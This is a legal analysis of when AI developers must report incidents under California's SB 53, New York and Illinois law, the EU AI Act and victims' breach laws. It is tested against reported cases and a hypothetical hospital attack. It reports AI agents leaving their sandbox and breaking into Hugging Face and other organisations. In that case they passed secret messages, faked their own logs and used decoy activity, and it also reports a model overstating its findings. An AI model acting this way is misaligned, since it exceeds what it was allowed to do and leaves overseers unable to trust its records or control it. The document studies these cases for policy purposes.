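Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. In its usage policy, which ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* reproduces, Anthropic tells customers that its Safeguards team "will implement detection and monitoring". Anthropic also says it regularly updates its detection methods. A large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty under SB 53. Breaking a promise to monitor that appears only in a usage policy carries no penalty under the Act unless the company has also misled people about catastrophic risk or its framework.

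EU law goes further, because Article 55, as act legal quotes it, requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. A company can hardly keep track of incidents without some effort to find them, so the article implies at least a limited duty to monitor, even for non-signatories such as Meta.

Signatories to the European Commission's code have accepted more specific tasks. They must carry out "appropriate post-market monitoring", and must also monitor their model in any products they offer that are built on it, such as a chatbot. The code suggests methods such as keeping privacy-preserving logs, collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions, and watching public forums and known malware. Signatories must consider these methods but can choose among them.

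Signatories have less choice about outside sources. They must review material such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that modify or build on the model, about any direct channels for reporting an incident. According to the code, developers need these arrangements in advance because relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident.

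### Attacks the developer cannot see

A developer that publishes its model's weights still has a duty to report, even though it cannot see how other people use the model. The laws in all three states cover any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", wherever the model runs. The person running the model normally has no such duty, so the developer will have to rely on victims, police and the press to learn of incidents. The EU exempts open models from some of its rules, but not if they pose systemic risk, so developers of open models that pose such risk must keep track of incidents too. One obvious way to do this is to monitor malware and public forums.

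Other customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Depending on the contracts, the cloud company may hold the prompts and account records while the developer sees neither. The developer must report any incident it learns of. The cloud company probably has no duty under the state laws to report misuse of the developer's model, even if it has trained a frontier model itself. Those laws require each developer to report only on "its" frontier models, which most naturally means those it trained. The developer could require the cloud company by contract to pass on alerts, but none of the state laws requires it to do so. In the EU, a company that builds someone else's model into a high-risk system may have its own reporting duty under Article 73.

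Some business customers insist on zero data retention, which means that the developer deletes their prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators may later have little except the alert. Security Arsenal's *Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026) describes an Anthropic programme that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring may catch an attack in progress. If it misses one, there may be no record to search when the victim reports it, although the developer's legal duty is unchanged. SB 53 does not require companies to keep prompts. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that companies redact from documents they publish under the Act.

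Responsibility is least clear when an attacker uses a version of the model that somebody else has modified. The modifier is probably not a frontier developer under California's definition, which depends on how much computing that person has used or intends to use. Modifying a model usually takes only a tiny fraction of the 10^26-operation threshold. California also counts the original training when it classifies the modified model, but that does not mean the modifier used all that computing.

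The original developer would probably have to report the attack if it found out, since "pertaining to" is a broad phrase, though it could argue that the altered version is no longer its model. The EU rule is clearer. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier would then have to report incidents itself. Few modifications are that large, so in most cases only the original developer could have the duty.

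### The incentive not to look

The more closely a developer monitors its models, the more incidents it will find to report, and each one may bring a deadline, a report that plaintiffs could use in court and possibly a fine. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", and expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These might expose a company that hid an incident, but they are less useful against a company that never looked for one.

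Developers probably have only a weak incentive to avoid looking for customer misuse. Companies were already looking for it before these laws existed, because attackers on their platforms harm their reputation, and most of what they find is not reportable in the three states. The incentive is stronger for agents that a developer runs internally, because an unprompted attack by one of them is more likely to fit the state definitions and only the developer has the records. OpenAI's framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

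A developer can learn of harm without looking for it, for example if a hospital sends it good evidence that the developer's model injured patients. Courts also sometimes treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge, a doctrine called wilful blindness. A manager who suspects that an agent has attacked another company and orders staff not to open the logs would have a poor defence. But the doctrine requires a specific suspicion, so it would not cover a company that merely spends little on monitoring.

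A safety framework can also expose a company that doesn't look for attacks, provided the framework is specific about monitoring. OpenAI responded to the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by telling Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A watchdog could not make a comparable complaint about monitoring if the company's framework set no standard for it.

Employees may know that their company is not looking for attacks. However, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but a failure to look may not be a violation unless the company's framework promised monitoring.

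A developer that missed an attack because it wasn't looking could have to pay damages if a victim sued. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care". A hospital suing for negligence could cite those words and argue that a careful developer would have monitored its agents, so the developer's ignorance should count against it.

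The EU has a more direct remedy. The AI Office can ask a company how it tracks incidents, and the Commission could in principle fine the company for failing to track them, without first finding an unreported attack.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One option would be to count the reporting deadline from the day when a careful developer would have known about the incident. The federal rule on health data breaches already treats a breach as discovered on the first day when the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Such a rule would penalise neglect by AI developers, but courts would have to decide how much of its customers' traffic a diligent company must examine, and a requirement to monitor could face constitutional objections.

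## Would the attacks known so far have had to be reported?

None of the attacks made public by early December 2026 clearly had to be reported in California, New York or Illinois. None is known to have killed or injured anyone, and none came near $1 billion in damage. Under the EU's broader rules, OpenAI probably had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. Whether several other attacks had to be reported depends on whether the rules cover a serious cybersecurity breach that causes none of the harms listed in the AI Act.

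The answers for New York and Illinois are hypothetical, because their reporting duties begin in January 2027. California's duty covers only incidents since January 1, 2026. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so the answers assume that every model discussed here exceeded the legal thresholds.

### The spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation and closed accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. On November 13 it published a report in which it attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government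 agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. They approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, allowed Claude to use stolen passwords, and chose which data to take.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks after Anthropic noticed the activity, and the law took effect the following January. If it had already applied, Anthropic would not have had to report the activity under it. The test is whether human oversight was meaningful, and someone who decides whether to break into a company meaningfully oversees the attack. A prosecutor could point out that half a dozen decisions are very few for an operation of that size, but the test does not depend on what share of the work people did. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*,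 written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026) likewise say that people directed and oversaw Claude even though it carried out most of the operations autonomously.

Anthropic also reported no injuries and no losses near the threshold, so the campaign would not have met the definition even if Claude had worked alone. The result would be the same under New York and Illinois law.

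Anthropic probably had no enforceable duty to report in the EU. The duty had already taken effect, but it may not yet have covered models released before August 2, 2025. Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the group had used. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025. Opus 4.1 came out on August 5, but it may count as a continuation of Opus 4, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same life cycle.

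If the model had been newer, whether Anthropic had to report the campaign would have depended on the dispute about serious breaches. If a serious breach is reportable in itself, the code's five-day limit would have expired while Anthropic was still investigating, nearly eight weeks before the public heard about the campaign.

### Two thefts by criminals

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Claude helped choose which files to take and how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with the authorities.

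The three states' list of conduct covers extortion only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a person was running this operation. Even if each of the 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the threshold. The case also came before SB 53 took effect, and the models then available were probably too old for the EU duty to be enforceable.

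The second theft is a better test because it continued into 2026. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported research by the Israeli firm Gambit Security on a hacker who had used Claude against Mexican government agencies for about a month from December 2025. According to Gambit, the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a breach. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved.

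Anthropic had no duty to report this attack to Cal OES. California's reporting duty was in force for the last part of the attack, but a person was writing the prompts and nobody was reported hurt. The agencies also still had their records, even if the records were worth a great deal.

EU law is less clear. Stealing personal data on this scale would probably satisfy the clause on fundamental rights if the victims were European. But that clause covers only breaches of duties under EU law, and the EU's data protection rules do not normally govern a Mexican tax authority's records about Mexicans. Anthropic would have had to report the theft only if a serious breach is enough and the AI Act extends to attacks outside the EU, and neither point is settled.

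### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had relaxed their usual safeguards and put them in a test environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. Without any person telling them to, the models left that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, contains most of the timeline.

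| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage. It makes repairs and later resumes testing. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
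| July 20 | OpenAI connects their activity to Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role. |
| July 28 | OpenAI says the models also used four accounts on four other services. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two outside research groups publish their own. |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems and reported it to law enforcement. Many experts suspected a foreign government, Bailey (2026) recalls in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). For five days after announcing the attack, Hugging Face could not name the attacker. OpenAI had the records that would have identified the attacker, but had not yet connected them to Hugging Face.

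The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained what OpenAI called limited private data, and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. In its first statement, as updated on July 28, it described the four accounts on other services as a much smaller matter. It said the models had only read data in two of them and that it was notifying the services' owners.

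OpenAI told Hugging Face, the public and the EU's AI Office. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Whether those authorities included Cal OES is not publicly known.

### Why the states probably did not require a report

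The attack clearly meets the condition that excludes most customer misuse, because a model carried it out with no human overseeing it. It is less clear whether the attack caused enough harm to require a report.

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, ruled out three of the four categories of critical safety incident because those require actual harm. Nobody had been injured, and the financial damage was limited. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also thought the attack probably fell below the states' thresholds, and pointed out that an incident this severe could therefore go entirely unreported. Bailey was more definite, writing that the attack "would not have triggered reporting" in any of the three states, but did not discuss the categories one by one.

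Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), agreed at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His opinion carries more weight than a commentator's because Cal OES receives the reports, although the Attorney General and the courts do not have to follow it.

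On the looser reading of SB 53, the incident might have had to be reported even without large-scale harm. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" can be small on this reading, provided that the event carried a risk of catastrophe. The agents had extensive access to a platform that many AI companies use, so they might have done far more damage than they did. But a prosecutor would have to show that this one incident carried a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nothing published so far establishes that, and the looser reading is also the weaker one.

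### How much doubt the deception category leaves

A model's deception of its developer is reportable even if nobody is harmed. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August investigation by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety research group Redwood Research largely answered that question. According to Mission Local, the investigators found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a deceptive technique under almost any definition, and it undermines monitoring if the developer relies on the log. Bailey mentions that the agents also used decoy activity during the attack, but this does not count as deceiving the developer if it misled only Hugging Face.

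The attack took place during an evaluation, but SB 53 excludes only evaluations that test whether a model would deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the attack.

The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that highly capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A model that can break into companies and falsify the records of its actions is harder to stop than one that can only break in. But Arnold and Llerena's objection that the actual harm was far from a catastrophe still applies.

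The deception argument was therefore much stronger at the end of August than in July, though a court could still reject it because of the last condition. Snow's statement came 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so it may not have taken the faked logs into account. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but doesn't answer the narrower question about deception.

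If the attack did qualify, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the deception. If it had known the relevant facts on July 20, its California report would have been due by August 4. Under the New York and Illinois rules, the deadline would have been July 23. OpenAI's public announcement on July 21 came before both dates, but an announcement is not a report to the state.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether July 20 is the right starting date. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' improvised communications, which another team had noticed in late May. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, which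 could cover events outside those 18 days as well as OpenAI's investigation and fixes. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Why the EU rules probably did require a report

Bastians and Herbosch consider the attack reportable under the AI Act. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful in *AI Goes Off Script* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026), because the attack arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists.

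The best argument that OpenAI had to report the attack is that it signed the code of practice. It promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and a break-in that reached dozens of servers at another company is serious by any ordinary standard. If the five days began on July 20, when OpenAI linked the attack to its models, the initial report would have been due by July 25. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission has described cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although its guidance is not binding.

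The case for a duty to report is weaker without the code. Hugging Face must have spent money repairing its systems, but nobody has shown that this amounts to "serious harm to property". The stolen data might support a claim under the fundamental rights clause if it included personal information about many people. OpenAI described the data as limited, which suggests that it did not, at least on the scale that the Commission's draft guidance requires. A developer that had refused to sign the code could therefore have defended a decision not to report.

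OpenAI might also rely on the AI Act's exemption for testing before release, since the main model in the attack was an unreleased research model. But the exemption is hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already on the market. OpenAI had distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the unreleased model, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

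This attack could be reportable partly because it involved a released model, and a future attack without one might not be. If the research model had acted alone, the Commission would have had to rely entirely on its argument that an escape ends the exemption. In this case, OpenAI could still argue that GPT-5.6 Sol did only a small part of the damage, but the AI Act also counts indirect causes. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office avoided a dispute about how much each model had contributed.

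### OpenAI's other incidents

After July, OpenAI disclosed more cases, and outsiders revealed others. The first that outsiders revealed was the May hijacking of a German-language website, which OpenAI's agents used as an improvised discussion forum. Reuters tied the incident to OpenAI in early September. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that the company had not reported it to the AI Office, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI did file an EU incident report about the site.

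On September 11, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had also targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

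OpenAI's decision about RubyGems is easier to defend than its initial silence about the website. If the agents only retrieved public information, there was no incident. If they tried to break in and failed, it was a near miss, which signatories do not have to report separately. The website's owner did lose control of it, but taking over one small website probably does not count as serious harm to property or a serious cybersecurity breach.

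OpenAI handled an incident in Australia worse. One of its agents breached a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

None of the four laws gives Australia a right to be told, and OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach to American or EU authorities either. There is no sign that it injured anyone, and a portal for statistics is less likely than a claims database to contain individual patients' records. A signatory to the code might still have to report it as a serious breach of a government system, if the code covers attacks outside the EU.

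Some incidents involved only an escape. The day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model left a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In an earlier test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview left its test environment because a simulated user had told it to, but Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note that it did not then attack any outside organisation. Neither incident meets the states' harm requirement, and in the EU both would be near misses at most.

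OpenAI published six more cases in mid-September (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*), along with a new internal framework for reporting incidents more quickly. According to Faisal, OpenAI said on October 1 that it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. Some of those organisations may have suffered harm that is still unknown, so it is too early to say that none of these intrusions was reportable.

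### Anthropic and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Faisal reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. Anthropic said this happened because a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests had left the models with internet access. It stopped all its cybersecurity testing on July 23 and notified the testing company and the three affected organisations on July 27.

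Probably none of the three states would have required a report, since no injuries or large losses are known. The deception category seems less likely to apply than in OpenAI's case, because a model that uses internet access left open by mistake has not necessarily deceived anyone.

Whether the intrusions had to be reported in the EU depends partly on how serious they were, which the published facts don't establish. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had names and the third model was described as unreleased, which suggests that Anthropic could use the testing exemption only for the third. If any intrusion was a serious breach, Anthropic, as a signatory, had to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if it had already told the victims.

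Anthropic's next disclosure, in October, was about something closer to a clerical mistake. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

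Filling in a public form is not a cyberattack, and the applications caused none of the harms in the four laws. Anthropic reported them to the government anyway. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for doing so. This demand came from the executive branch and was not a law passed by Congress.

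Google took longer to tell the public about its incident. During a cybersecurity test run by an outside laboratory, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this on September 18. According to Fischer and Presta, Google had waited nearly two months and spoke only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The three states probably required no report, for the same reasons as in Anthropic's case. The EU's five-day limit, if it applied, had expired long before then. Google could have met it by filing a confidential report, so its public silence does not prove it broke the rules.

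The Commission may soon have to take a position on some of these questions. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though Faisal adds that the decision may be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still considering the companies' answers to its requests for information. Proceedings about these attacks could test whether the exemption for research and testing still applies after a model escapes.

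### What the known cases leave out

GovAI found that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. A reporter revealed the German website case, and another reporter's questions prompted Google's statement. Reports to the states are confidential, so the public could not have learned of an incident directly from such a report.

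The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many reportable attacks have happened. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures of containment, and that other developers could have had failures without disclosing them. Within two months, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents too. Faisal reports that by October Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, was citing more than 20 documented cases in 2026 of developers losing control of a model.

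Customer misuse is even harder to count, because a developer that closes a criminal's account may tell no one, and in most cases the three state laws do not require it to. A company that accidentally breaks into another company's systems, by contrast, will usually have to tell the victim eventually.

The table gives the most likely answer for each case.

| Case | California | New York and Illinois, if in force | EU |
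|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on about 30 targets with Claude, 2025 | No, even if SB 53 had been in force | No | Probably not, because the model was probably too old |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations with Claude, 2025 | No, even if SB 53 had been in force | No | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Theft of Mexican government records with Claude, 2025–26 | No | No | Only if a serious breach is enough and the Act covers attacks outside the EU |
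| OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably not, but arguable as deception | Probably not, but arguable as deception | Probably yes for OpenAI as a signatory; doubtful under the Act alone |
| OpenAI agents' hijacking of a German website, May 2026 | No | No | Probably not, though OpenAI filed a report |
| OpenAI agents' activity on RubyGems, May 2026 | No | No | Probably not; a near miss at most |
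| OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful, because the victim was outside the EU |
| Anthropic models' access to three organisations, 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain; depends on severity and the testing exemption |
| Gemini's access to three companies, 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain, for the same reasons |
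| Claude's 20 visa applications, 2026 | No | No | No |

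## How does a developer's report relate to the victim's own duties?

The developer and the victim have separate duties, and a report by one does not fulfill the other's duty. The victim reports that someone broke into its systems or took personal data. The developer reports its model's part in a harm, usually to a different office. None of the four AI laws requires the developer to warn the victim, though other law occasionally does.

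### Why one report does not replace the other

SB 53 makes its duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and relieves no party of those other duties. A hospital with its own duty to report an attack therefore still has to do so even if an AI company has already told Cal OES about it, and the AI company can't leave the reporting to the hospital.

That would probably be true even without the clause, because the duties fall on different organisations. The clause matters more when one company has both duties. Suppose a thief breaks into a developer's servers, copies a frontier model's weights and the Social Security numbers of the developer's staff, and later uses the model in an attack that injures someone. As a victim, the developer must tell its staff about the stolen numbers under California's data breach law. It must also report a critical safety incident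 to Cal OES once it discovers that the theft led to an injury.

In the EU, too, a report to the AI Office does not count as notice to a data protection authority, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR's duties intact.

### What victims must report

Two of the four sets of rules that matter most for the comparison are NIS2 and CIRCIA. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as hospitals and power companies. Each member state puts it into national law. CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, is a US federal law from 2022.

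| Law | What the victim reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, where feasible | National data protection authority |
| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident that does or could seriously disrupt its services or harm others | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, notification within 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | National cybersecurity authority or response team |
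| CIRCIA, not yet in effect | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing that the incident occurred; 24 hours after paying | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| State data breach laws | Theft of listed kinds of personal information | Varies; 30 days in California and New York | The people affected and often the state attorney general |

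CIRCIA's duties depend on a rule that CISA has not yet issued. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still under review on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

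These laws apply whether or not the attacker used AI, and most of their thresholds are far lower than those in the state AI laws. The theft of one clinic's patient files can trigger the clinic's duties, even if the thief closely supervised the model. The victim's report is therefore the only one the law requires for most misuse by a developer's customers in the United States.

### Must the developer warn the victim?

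The 24-hour rule on imminent danger is the closest thing to a duty to warn in the state AI laws, but it requires disclosure to an appropriate authority. A developer could occasionally satisfy the rule by telling the victim, because a victim such as a city police department might be an appropriate authority, though a private hospital is not.

Article 55 of the AI Act mentions the AI Office and national authorities, but not victims. The code of practice adds some indirect pressure to tell victims, because a signatory cannot treat an incident as resolved until it has adopted measures to repair the harm where possible. A developer probably could not help repair a hospital's network, for example, without telling the hospital.

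A contract seldom fills the gap, because the victim of a customer's misuse usually has no relationship with the developer. If the hospital also buys access to the developer's models, its contract may promise notice of security incidents, but such promises typically cover only the hospital's own account, not an attack launched from someone else's.

Article 33(2) of the GDPR creates a duty to warn, but for a different situation. It requires a processor, which handles personal data on behalf of a controller, to notify the controller without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach. The controller is the party that decides why and how to use the data. If a hospital uses a developer's model to draft discharge letters and an intruder steals those letters from the developer's servers, the developer must tell the hospital.

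The duty in Article 33(2) fits customer misuse badly. Stolen patient records may pass through the developer's servers, because an agent sends whatever it reads to the model. But the developer would then be handling the records on the criminal's behalf, so Article 33(2), if it applied at all, would require the developer to notify the criminal.

The article could apply if the hospital's own agent, running on the developer's servers, leaked records instead of summarising them as instructed. The hospital would then be both the customer and the victim.

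Negligence law is the least certain basis for a duty to warn the victim. American courts do not generally require anyone to warn a stranger about another person's crime. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), however, the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A targeted hospital could argue that a developer reading a criminal's transcript is in a similar position, since the developer knows who the target is and can contact it. The developer would reply that the court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and that selling access to software creates no such relationship.

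I think this reply would succeed in most cases of customer misuse.

The hospital's case is stronger after an unprompted attack, because courts more readily impose a duty on someone whose own conduct created the danger. Even then, a hospital whose patients were physically harmed would have a much stronger claim than a company that lost only money, since California courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

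### When a warning starts the victim's deadline

A developer's warning can start the victim's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, depending on how much evidence comes with it. Under 2023 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, a controller is "aware" of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a tip from outside, the controller may investigate briefly to find out whether a breach occurred, and the 72 hours do not run during that time. But if the tip includes clear evidence, the controller is aware at once and the 72 hours begin.

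If a developer tells a hospital only that one of the developer's customers may have been probing its network, the hospital can check its logs before the 72 hours start, but they have probably started if the developer attaches a list of copied patient files.

The European Commission used a similar test in its 2024 NIS2 regulation for cloud companies and other digital providers. That regulation does not cover hospitals, but national authorities may well apply the same reasoning to them. In its 2024 proposed rule under CIRCIA, CISA expected a victim's preliminary analysis to take hours rather than days.

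A victim is unlikely to gain time by ignoring a developer's warning. The Board expects controllers to investigate promptly, and the reasonable-diligence test in the American rule on health data would count against a hospital that failed to do so. California's 30-day deadline for telling affected people runs from "discovery or notification" of the breach, so a credible message from a developer could start it directly.

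The victim's answer can start the developer's deadline in turn, if it brings the first news of an injury.

### A hospital attacked by a developer's customer

Suppose a criminal uses a paid account to direct an AI agent throughout an attack on a large hospital in Belgium. The developer has signed the EU code, and its model is recent enough for the reporting duty to apply.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Reports | What each side still does not know |
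|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 7 | The agent breaks in and copies 300,000 patients' records. Working by hand, the criminal adds a hidden administrator account. | None | Neither the hospital nor the developer knows about the break-in. |
| Wednesday, June 9 | The developer's investigators read the transcript, identify the hospital and close the customer's account. | The developer's five days begin. | The hospital knows nothing. The developer cannot see the hidden account. |
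| Monday, June 14, 9 a.m. | The developer telephones the hospital and describes the login the agent used. | The developer files its initial report with the AI Office. | The hospital does not know whether the caller is genuine. |
| Monday, June 14, 3 p.m. | The hospital finds the login and a large transfer of files in its own logs. | The hospital's 24-hour and 72-hour limits begin. | The hospital does not know who the customer is. |
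| Tuesday, June 15 | The hospital continues its search. | The hospital sends its NIS2 early warning, due by 3 p.m. | The hospital has not found the hidden account. |
| Wednesday, June 16 | The hospital finishes counting the copied records. | The hospital files its GDPR and NIS2 notifications, a day early. | Neither knows where the records are now. |
| Friday, June 18 | The criminal returns through the hidden account and locks the hospital's systems with ordinary software. A patient dies during a transfer elsewhere. | The hospital tells both authorities about the new attack. | The developer does not know about the second attack or the death. |
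| Friday, June 25 | The developer reads about the death in a newspaper. | The developer must add the death to its report. | Neither knows whether the patient would have survived without the transfer. |

The developer knew about the break-in for five days before it called the hospital. That delay broke none of the AI laws, and the deadline for reporting to the AI Office did not shorten it. If the developer had called on June 9, the hospital would have had nine days instead of four to find the hidden account before the criminal came back.

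The death probably belongs in the developer's report even though the model took no part in the second attack. Without the agent's break-in, the criminal could not have added the hidden account, so the model indirectly led to the death. The developer's next update is due by July 12, but the code allows only ten days for an initial report of a death, so a cautious developer would report the death by July 5. The hospital must submit its final NIS2 report by July 16. It must also tell the patients about the stolen records if the theft puts them at high risk, as the theft of medical records usually does.

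If the hospital were in Sacramento, the developer would not have to report the attack to Cal OES, because a person directed it. The hospital would still have to tell the state health department and the affected patients within 15 business days under California law. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, sets an outer limit of 60 days, here August 13, for telling patients and the federal health department. CIRCIA may also require a report to CISA within 72 hours. In *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), the email security company Paubox advised health care organisations to plan for that deadline alongside HIPAA's.

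### Conflicting accounts, and offices that do not compare them

The developer's and the victim's reports may disagree even when both are honest, because each side works from its own records. A model can also be wrong about whether it succeeded. In its account of the 2025 spying campaign, Anthropic wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A developer relying on a transcript could therefore report a theft that never happened, and the hospital's logs would be better evidence.

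The logs may be worse evidence if the intruder deleted some of them. An official who had both reports could notice the gap, but no AI law requires anyone to compare them. The AI Act, for example, does not require the AI Office to check a developer's report against the one the hospital sent to a national authority.

Victims already have trouble reporting to many separate agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office panel that heard how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA will require federal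 agencies to forward incident reports to CISA within 24 hours, but this requirement does not bind Cal OES or New York's DIGIT.

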